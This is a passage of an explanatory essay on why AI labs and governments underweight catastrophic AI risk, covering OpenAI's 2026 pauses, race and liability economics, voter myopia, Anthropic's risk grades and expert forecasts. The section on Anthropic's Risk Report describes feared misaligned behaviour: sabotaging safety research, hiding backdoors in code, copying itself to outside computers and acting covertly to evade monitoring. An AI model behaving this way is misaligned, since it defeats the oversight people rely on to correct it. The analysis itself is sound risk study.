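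But September came only two months after the attack, when concern ought to be high on either account. The pauses were also short. Two weeks after announcing the slowdown, OpenAI published OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. (A company that has learned could do the same, if the safeguards are good enough.)

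Outside pressure is another possible explanation. By August, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Executives might have slowed down to protect the company's reputation without giving catastrophe any more weight than before. If so, the caution could disappear once the pressure does, even if everyone still remembers the attack. After the September incident, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

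The obvious test is whether OpenAI keeps its new limits through a year without incidents. If it dropped its ban on internet access during training, or cut its monitoring sharply, after nothing more than a quiet year, that would be good evidence that its concern was fading. Keeping the limits would be weaker evidence that it had learned, because concern can fade slowly. Flood insurance was still near its peak a year after the flood. Suppose a lab that has learned has a 95% chance of keeping its limits through a quiet year, and a lab whose concern is fading has a 70% chance. Starting from even odds, there is only a 58% chance that a lab has learned if it keeps the limits, but an 86% chance that its concern is fading if it drops them. These percentages are invented, but the imbalance would remain for any fairly slow rate of fading.

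A lab might also have good reasons to loosen a limit, such as a cheaper monitor that catches just as much. But it should be able to justify the change with a test, not just with the time that has passed without a reported incident. A year with few reported incidents is reassuring only if few occurred. A lab that monitors less will find fewer incidents and its record will look safer, so outsiders would need to know how much activity the lab monitors as well as how many incidents it reports.

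Another useful test is whether the caution spreads to dangers that have not yet caused an incident. If OpenAI learned in July that written warnings can come true, it should now give more weight to its other warnings, including those about weapons. If it is reacting mainly to a vivid memory, it would strengthen only the barriers that failed. Most of the measures announced by November concerned containing and monitoring models, including a system introduced on November 9 to track and stop AI workloads. These measures would help against several kinds of harm, so they are consistent with either explanation.

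Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the August effort looked genuine. Freedman said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended.

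## When ignoring the risk pays the decision maker

A lab's leaders could judge the chance of a catastrophe correctly and still go ahead, because most of the loss would fall on other people. The banker who saw no point in a severe stress test reasoned similarly, expecting the government to save the bank. A better forecast may not change what such people do, because they haven't misjudged the odds.

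### A lab that knows the odds

Suppose a lab cares only about its own gains and losses. It will proceed if

B > p × s × L

where B is the lab's private gain, p is the probability of the catastrophe, L is the total loss and s is the share of that loss the lab would bear.

In the earlier example, a release would bring in $2 billion but would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, a loss of $10 trillion. Suppose the company is worth $500 billion and courts would make it pay for the deaths until its money ran out. It would then bear 5% of the loss, so its expected loss is 0.001 × $500 billion, or $500 million, which is a quarter of its gain. The company releases the model, although the expected loss to everyone is $10 billion.

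Society is $8 billion worse off on average, before counting the model's benefits to other people. Those benefits might exceed $8 billion, since customers often value a product at more than they pay for it. A lab that counts only its own gains and losses can therefore be too cautious as well as too reckless.

This lab would release the model at any probability below 1 in 250, while a lab that counted the whole loss would release it only below 1 in 5,000. An outsider who assumed that the lab was counting the whole loss would conclude that it was underweighting the risk, treating a 1 in 1,000 chance as 1 in 20,000. The outsider can't tell from the release alone whether the lab discounted the probability or other people's losses.

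The risk of dying in the catastrophe themselves would do little to deter leaders with a 1% stake in the lab's gain, which is worth $20 million. At $10 million per life, a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying is equivalent to losing $10,000. Even a leader who valued their own life at a hundred times that $10 million would count the risk as a $1 million loss. Concern for strangers would deter them more. The lab would hold back if its leaders counted more than a fifth of the total loss as their own, and real leaders may well care that much.

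The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that companies' incentives may not lead them to the level of safety that would be best for society, partly because many harms from AI fall on third parties.

### What one lab achieves by stopping

If a lab with rivals stops, the total risk may fall very little. Suppose three labs are about to release similar models, and an attacker needs only one of them to build the weapon. If one lab withholds its model, the attacker can use another, so the chance of catastrophe might fall only from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. That saves $1 billion in expected losses but costs the lab $2 billion, a net loss even if the lab counts every death in full. If all three labs withheld their models, they would together give up $6 billion and prevent $10 billion in expected losses.

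Anthropic has made a version of this argument, saying that a meaningful pause would require several leading labs in several countries to take part, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

The economist Li Gan built a more detailed model of the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A faster lab is more likely to win the prize, and it counts only a third of the risk its speed adds.

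Gan measures risk as a running total H, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers H by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future gains, κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a month's delay must lower H by about 0.083 for a lab to accept it. If one rule bound all three labs, none could gain a lead by speeding up, and together they would count the whole risk. They would then accept a month's delay that lowered H by only 0.0025, about 1/33 as much.

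When all three labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 6%. If only one lab slows to the common pace, its rivals also slow somewhat, but the chance falls only to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction under the common rule.

Even though none of these labs counts harm to the public, all of them would still be better off in a slower race, but none can slow the race alone.

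Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ at the value that would make labs race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The model shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether real competition is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead, a racing lab accepts a delay that lowers H by 0.017.

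In this model, labs race faster when they do more safety research, which offsets part of the benefit. If every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. Gan expects the same problem with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop models.

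Competition doesn't always lead to a race, though. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that watch each other's progress and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high enough, the leading firm profits by pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. At risk levels in between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that stops holding back can build a lead before its rival notices.

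A correct estimate of the risk can matter even to entirely selfish firms. Two firms might race because they underestimate the danger, even though both would hold back if they knew how large it was.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that some people at the labs say they are worried and can't safely slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus*, 2026). If sincere, such statements suggest that the labs are racing despite believing in the risk. But such statements are easy to make, and Fudenberg and Koh note that critics expect government intervention mainly to protect the profits of established firms. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also show that a lab can stop some of its work without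 waiting for its rivals, at least for a few weeks.

### Why liability alone cannot deter a firm

If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have good reason to prevent it. But a company can't pay more than its assets are worth, so any harm beyond that amount costs it nothing.

The lab in the example is worth $500 billion. A safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would save society an expected $5 billion but the lab only $250 million. A safeguard that cut the number of deaths from a million to 100,000 would save the lab nothing, because it would still owe $1 trillion, twice its worth.

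Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect. Compulsory insurance could make a firm pay part of the cost in advance through its premiums, though only up to the policy's limit.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that this is the main problem with large AI developers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover, but several start-ups might have gone bankrupt, based on their mid-2025 finances. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout suspects that overconfidence and the race for market share matter at least as much.

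That may be right for a $20 billion accident, but a million deaths would cost 500 times as much. That cost would exceed the value of even the largest companies Trout considered, and no one could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

### What voters reward

Politicians can also win fewer votes by preparing for disasters than by paying for relief afterward. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. When a county received more relief money, the President's party won a larger share of its vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

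Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million of damage in the next four-year election cycle, or more than $7 per dollar. Over the longer run, allowing for interest and for projects wearing out, each dollar prevented about $15 of damage. This is an average, and the next dollar would probably prevent less if governments had already funded the most urgent projects.

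"Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) estimates that about $27,000 of relief spending won the President's party one extra vote, while the same amount spent on preparedness would have prevented around $400,000 of damage but won no votes. A President who understood disaster risk perfectly could therefore still prefer to spend on relief.

Voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, which suggests they were responding to money they had personally received. They didn't reward preparedness even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term, so delays in finishing projects don't seem to be the main explanation.

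Perhaps voters value prevention but never hear about it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention before relief, while 20% would do the opposite. Local and state ballot measures on disaster prevention were also as likely to pass as other measures, which supports the idea that voters otherwise lack information, since a ballot measure tells them what they are deciding on. Politicians may also be misinformed, as legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

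If so, politicians neglect prevention partly because they misjudge what would win them votes. Publicity could then change their incentives without a new law. Politicians would presumably find it harder to win credit for preventing an AI catastrophe than a flood, because voters have seen floods and can imagine what a flood wall prevents.

### What officials say gets in the way

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. The interviews took place in late 2019 and 2020, before the current debate about AI.

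Many interviewees thought governments were poorly prepared for a global catastrophe and would act only after a disaster. They mentioned short-term incentives, such as the need to respond to the daily news and compete with other agencies for budgets. They also described economic and strategic competition between countries. One said strict rules in one place might just push businesses elsewhere, which is the race argument applied to governments.

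But some of the neglect seemed almost accidental. One interviewee compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who have no time to think far ahead. The same person hoped to be able to tell a general about working on existential risk without seeming like a "doomsday prepper". In these cases, ignoring the risk may not benefit anyone. A clearer explanation or an official whose job is to raise the subject might help, though neither would remove the competition between countries.

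The study had only 16 interviewees, found through personal contacts and referrals, so it can't show how common these obstacles are. Interviews are also a poor way to detect biased judgement. Officials can see that their budget rewards short-term work, but they may not notice that a long safe record has made them complacent.

### Telling bias from incentive

Better information could change a lab's decision if the lab underestimates the risk. But if it judges the risk correctly and others bear the loss, changing its decision will usually take different payoffs or binding rules. Suppose the lab in the example learns that the chance of catastrophe is really 1 in 500, twice what it thought. It still releases the model, because its own expected loss is only $1 billion. If it had to bear half the total loss, it would hold the model back even at its original estimate of 1 in 1,000.

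People who profit from a release have a reason to persuade themselves that it is safe, so a bad incentive could also lead them to sincerely underestimate the risk. A new forecast might not help much then, because they would have a reason to doubt it.

The most useful evidence would come from cases where either the information or the payoffs changed, but not both. For example, if a lab delayed a release after an alarming test result that no customer, regulator or rival knew about, the information probably made the difference. If labs became more cautious after a new law made them bear more of the loss, without revealing anything new about their models, that would point to incentives. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 don't separate the two explanations, because the attack on Hugging Face both revealed a danger and put the company under public pressure.

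Internal records could also help if they showed how likely the leaders thought a catastrophe was and what they stood to gain and lose. In the example, self-interest alone would keep the lab from releasing a model once its leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 250 or higher. If they put it at 1 in 100 and the lab released the model anyway, private gain could not explain the decision.

An experiment on a simplified AI race suggests that neither explanation may be enough. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on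 the group.

Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. They knew the risk and bore it themselves, so self-interest should have made them more careful at 90%. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. Participants who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only some analyses. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

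## How AI labs and governments judge catastrophic outcomes

A lab's private estimate of a risk would help outsiders tell whether the lab underweights it because of bias or because of incentives, but labs rarely publish a number and instead give verbal grades. In August 2026, Anthropic graded one kind of catastrophic risk from its models as "low". The same month, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in a new model. Governments have begun to require such assessments but have not settled on a method for making them.

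### From a test score to a grade

Labs usually start with capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. They then compare the results with thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has four. The first is whether a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second is whether it could stand in for the rare experts who can design new ones. The third is whether a model could sabotage the work people trust it with and so make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth is whether a model could automate research or speed it up dramatically, starting with AI research.

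The research threshold is the most precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, fitting two years of progress into one, and automation was a plausible cause. For example, if the effective computing power behind the best models normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. The policy has no such figure for catastrophe and uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", with existential threats as an example.

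Jackson, Raman and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, that a capability test doesn't measure risk. A model that can help design a weapon does harm only if someone wants the weapon, gets past the safeguards, obtains the materials and escapes detection. Labs therefore also write threat models, which describe the steps from an ability to a catastrophe. They then argue that some steps are unlikely or blocked, and the grade summarizes that argument.

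Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a test that every new model passes can't show how much more dangerous the newest one is. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

### How Anthropic reached "low"

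Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had on July 15, including an unreleased one it calls Model 2. One section deals with misalignment, which roughly means that a model's reasoning is unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles its developer wrote for it. The concern is that a model could deliberately do lasting damage, for example by undermining safety research, hiding back doors in code or copying itself to outside computers.

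Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, follows the argument claim by claim. Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about from two hidden kinds, one that affects a model's behaviour broadly and one that appears only in particular situations. For each kind, it breaks the risk down as

expected harm = probability of the misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

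Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, because in tests they were bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they were doing. It also argues that the misalignment it knows about causes little expected harm. It considers broad hidden misalignment very unlikely, because experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and tests of the current models would probably have revealed it. It is less sure about misalignment that appears only in particular situations, but thinks its monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe. Finally, it argues that its list of threats is complete enough and that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

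According to Mowshowitz, the claims together would have supported a grade of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. When it released a later model, Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) kept "very low" but put the risk higher than for earlier models.

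The argument leans heavily on the first claim, and Anthropic acknowledges that several others would fail if it were wrong. Suppose the chance of dangerous hidden misalignment is 1% and safeguards would miss it 10% of the time, for a total risk of 0.1%. If the model can in fact act covertly, both figures are too low, because the tests and the monitoring both depend on the model giving itself away. Say they should be 10% and 50%, which makes the risk 5%. Someone who is 95% sure of the first claim should then put the risk at 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%. A small doubt about one premise has more than tripled the estimate. (All of these figures are invented.)

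Mowshowitz thinks "low" was about the right grade but doubts several of the claims behind it. Anthropic relies on noticing bad behaviour, yet it found the three break-ins described earlier only when it went back and looked. Mowshowitz also sees little reason to expect safeguards to contain a model that was broadly misaligned without anyone knowing.

METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed two sections of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data. METR agreed that the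 catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's decision in November that its newest model had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity needn't double progress. Careful readers could therefore disagree about whether an estimate of 1.9 puts the company close to the threshold or well short of it.

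### What a verbal grade leaves open

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell what probability "low" stands for. In the earlier example, releasing the model was worthwhile for society if the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000, and for the lab alone if it was below 1 in 250. A reader could reasonably call both chances low.

Small risks also add up across reports. Each report covers the models a company has at the time, and the August report spanned about six months. If "low" meant a 0.5% chance of catastrophe per report, the total risk over ten years, or 20 reports, would be 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10% (presumably meaning most or all of them). His estimate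 can be consistent with "low" because he was also talking about future models and other companies' models, which the report doesn't cover.

A risk grade can also rest on a false belief about safeguards. Anthropic had graded the risk of its models helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low". It later found that filters meant to block such help had been off for some of its contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the correction, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) puts the gap at eleven months. The actual danger may have stayed small, because contractors are a much narrower group than the public, but the safeguards were weaker than the graders believed.

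### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk than Anthropic's policy does. Jackson and colleagues summarise the law as defining a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must assess such risks and publish their assessments and safeguards. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and to report serious incidents.

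Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice, which helps them comply with the AI Act, agree to estimate and model "systemic" risks from their most advanced models. They must use "state of the art" methods, but the Code doesn't define these, and Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what they are. Two developers could therefore both follow the Code and produce estimates that can't be compared.

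Governments also keep registers that rank national risks by likelihood and impact. The UK's 2023 register covered the next five years for accidents and natural hazards and the next two years for deliberate attacks. It listed AI without a score, as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds up gradually. A short horizon works fairly well for floods, because a flood with a 1% chance each year has about a 5% chance over five years. But it can lead governments to underrate a danger that may be negligible for six years and then serious, which is especially harmful if preparing for it would take longer than five years.

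### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent set of expert estimates. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 AI risks in their own field, the experts estimated the harm over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

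The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies took no new measures. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, both estimates fell to about 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

These figures are less alarming than they sound, mainly because the definition of catastrophe was broad. An outcome counted if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. A 10% chance of catastrophe may therefore include a substantial chance of financial losses on a scale that has happened before, and the totals don't separate this from the chance of mass death.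 The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because estimates already put the yearly damage from some AI risks above that.

The 18 chances can't simply be combined either. If the risks were independent, eighteen 10% chances would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely. If they all tended to happen together, the chance of at least one might be little higher than the largest single estimate, about 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how the risks were related, but think they are probably correlated.

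Averages also hide disagreement. If nine experts put a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 95%, the average is 10.4%, a figure none of them believes. The researchers found the most disagreement about these extreme outcomes.

To qualify as experts, panel members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. People who study AI risks and volunteer for a survey about them are probably more worried than other AI experts. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% took part. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and all of them claimed expertise in it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists may be less well calibrated than people with a record of accurate forecasts.

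MIT's study summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That seems right if a catastrophe means a million deaths, but it is harder to defend if it means a $100 billion loss, since the United States has endured hurricanes that destructive for decades.

### Forecasters with a track record

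The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022. For months, AI experts and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars, tried to change each other's minds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

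The tournament's near-term estimates were far below the Delphi panel's. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. However, the tournament's definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, so both sets of figures could be right.

The institute later scored the questions that had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had expected an AI system to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. This weakens any low risk estimate that depended on slow progress. It is weaker evidence against estimates that depended on people keeping control of powerful AI, because a forecaster who misjudges when a technology will arrive can still be right about how dangerous it will be.

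In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplied the figures for Gan's model of the AI race, forecast much faster AI progress than it had before. Its forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Earlier in the year, none of them had thought it more likely than not before 2029. These forecasts are about AI's capabilities rather than catastrophe, but if they are right, the most serious dangers would fall well within the period a five-year risk register covers, and a report on last July's models would be a poor guide to next July's.

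### Whether these probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor regard the extinction estimates as guesses that should not guide policy, because neither comparable cases nor a reliable theory supports them. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, a set of comparable cases that statisticians call a reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for extinction from AI, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

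Astronomers have a reliable theory of asteroid impacts because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand how the frequency falls as the size rises. Nobody has an equivalent law for the technology and politics that AI risk depends on. A forecaster's good record on elections is no evidence of skill at predicting AI risk, which is so different.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. Under one common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while exaggerating a tiny chance costs almost nothing, as with the imagined forecaster who never goes below 1%. An unsure forecaster therefore does best by leaning towards the high end. (This pressure is weaker for extinction, since nobody would be around to score the forecast.)

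Their deepest objection is political. They argue that a democratic government has to give reasons that people who don't share the experts' worldview could accept. People burdened by restrictions on the free release of AI models, for instance, could fairly ask for a better reason than "experts guessed 10%."

In reply, Philip Tetlock, a forecasting researcher who helped organise the tournament, argues that events which look unique often belong to several reference classes. Greece leaving the euro would have been the first exit of its kind, but it would also have been a failed negotiation and a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for politics but think extinction from AI is too unlike any past event for the argument to apply.

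Extinction caused by AI is probably unprecedented in a way that many other AI catastrophes are not. Criminals and states attacked computer networks long before AI could help them, and there is data on how often they tried and succeeded. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that starts from such data and asks experts how much AI changes each step. Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks a year on a type of target, 2% succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $300 million. People can then debate each estimate separately, which is more useful than arguing about a single overall probability.

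Even this method has serious gaps, and the workshop report lists many of them:

- Incident records often don't show whether attackers used AI. As AI becomes a normal part of attacks, researchers will also lose the baseline of attacks without it.
- Most current models treat the steps of an attack as independent. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of success, independence makes the whole attack 3% likely to succeed. If an attacker skilled enough for one step is skilled enough for all of them, the figure is 50%.
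- Attackers and defenders adapt to each other, which standard models capture poorly.
- Experts struggle to give sound estimates when they have no data to start from.

The report also finds no consensus on which type of model suits which risk. Nuclear engineers had an easier task when they began calculating the chance of reactor accidents in the 1970s, because they could list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Developers can't do that for a general-purpose AI system. Still, Jackson and colleagues think building a model is worthwhile even before it yields a trustworthy number, because people have to state their assumptions and can see where evidence is missing.

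A second reply is that judging risk without numbers has the same problem. A grade of "low" has no better reference class than an estimate of 10%, and a government that does nothing because the odds are unknown is still acting as if they were small. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a grade at least doesn't imply false precision. But a company that releases a model because its risk was graded "low" relies on that grade as much as a regulator would rely on a percentage.

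### Signs of underweighting

The corrected weapons grade is the clearest case of an estimate that was too low. The misalignment grade may be another, since Anthropic raised it only after incidents had occurred, but a first failure should change a sensible person's estimate, as the example of the valve and the wall showed. The superforecasters were skilled and had no product to sell, yet they expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

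It is much harder to show that labs believe their estimates but give them too little weight, since that requires comparing a decision with a number. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its risk grade without broadly slowing development, and that it didn't plan to release Model 2. Withholding the model could be a sign of caution, but Mowshowitz notes that it may be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic may not want to help rivals speed up.

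Anthropic's prospectus is further evidence that labs see the danger and go ahead anyway. SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. In the same filing, according to The Straits Times, the company emphasised that it must keep releasing models to stay competitive. A prospectus is weak evidence of what executives believe, because companies list as many risks as they can to protect themselves from lawsuits. Whether going ahead counts as a failure to act also still depends on whether Anthropic is right about what would happen if it paused alone.

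Governments are even harder to assess, because they have mostly asked developers to judge the risk and have published few estimates of their own. The experts' range gives only a rough check. Even the lowest tournament forecast, a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths by 2030, implies 80,000 expected deaths, so a government that ignored the risk entirely would be underweighting it by that standard. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody could detect a large exaggeration, the true chance might be one in a million, or 800 expected deaths. SB 53 shows that at least one government is paying attention, although the duties described here are to assess and disclose the risk, not to keep it below a fixed level.

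Labs could make their decisions easier to check by stating the range of probabilities each grade covers. Anthropic already uses a numerical threshold for automated research, so outsiders can at least argue about whether 1.9 is close enough to 2. If "low" has no stated range, Anthropic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe could rise tenfold and the published grade might stay the same.

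## Restating the odds and simulating the experience

Even if Anthropic published a range for "low", such as a chance of up to 1 in 200 per report, readers might still treat that risk as zero. Two proposed corrections keep the estimate but present it differently. One restates the odds over a longer period, and the other lets people draw simulated outcomes or walk through a simulated disaster. Neither changes who would bear the loss, so they probably won't do much about bad incentives. The best evidence that either works would be how much people then spend on real protection, which researchers have rarely measured.

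### The same odds over 25 years

A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 1 − 0.99^25, or 22%, chance of flooding at least once in 25 years. The economist Howard Kunreuther recommended telling homeowners the second figure. Carrier Management (2015) quotes him as saying, "People pay attention." One reason this might work is that people ignore risks below a threshold of concern. Someone with a 5% threshold would dismiss the 1% figure but not the 22% one. People also tend to underestimate long-run risks when they have to work them out themselves.

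Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found in two studies that people perceived more danger when flood information covered a longer period, such as 30 years, rather than one year. In a third study, photographs of flooded houses also raised perceived risk. At a workshop on flood forecasting, Gutscher (2010) recommended using longer periods, though nobody had yet tested whether this restatement changed people's behavior.

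Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) ran six online experiments for *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*. In the first four, participants started with $95, or the equivalent in a made-up currency. In each of 15 rounds they could pay a small premium or run a 1% chance of losing 100 times as much, so the premium equalled the expected loss. Some participants read the chance of a loss in one round (1%), and others read the chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds (26%). The researchers paid about one participant in 100 according to their choices. The table shows how many people paid the premium in the first round.

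| Experiment | Participants | Chose protection after reading 1% | Increase after reading 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 1,076 | 58% | 11.7 points |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62% | 15.2 points |
| Flood insurance, with losses carried over between rounds | 1,051 | 56% | 12.5 points |
| Flood insurance, residents of flood-prone counties | 1,019 | 72% | 5.7 points |

The effect lasted through all 15 rounds, although participants learned after each one whether a loss had occurred. The one exception was among residents of flood-prone counties, for whom the effect vanished for a round right after a flood. Insured residents tended to drop their cover then, perhaps because they thought another flood was unlikely so soon. The effect's persistence is encouraging, because safe experience can weaken a warning. But these participants read the odds before their first choice, which is also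 when the warnings in Barron and colleagues' experiments worked best.

The period doesn't have to be long. In a fifth experiment, five-year odds raised purchases by 14 points and 30-year odds by 17, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even 200-year odds did no better. But some people who had read the five-year odds seemed to decide after five safe rounds that the danger had passed, and stopped buying.

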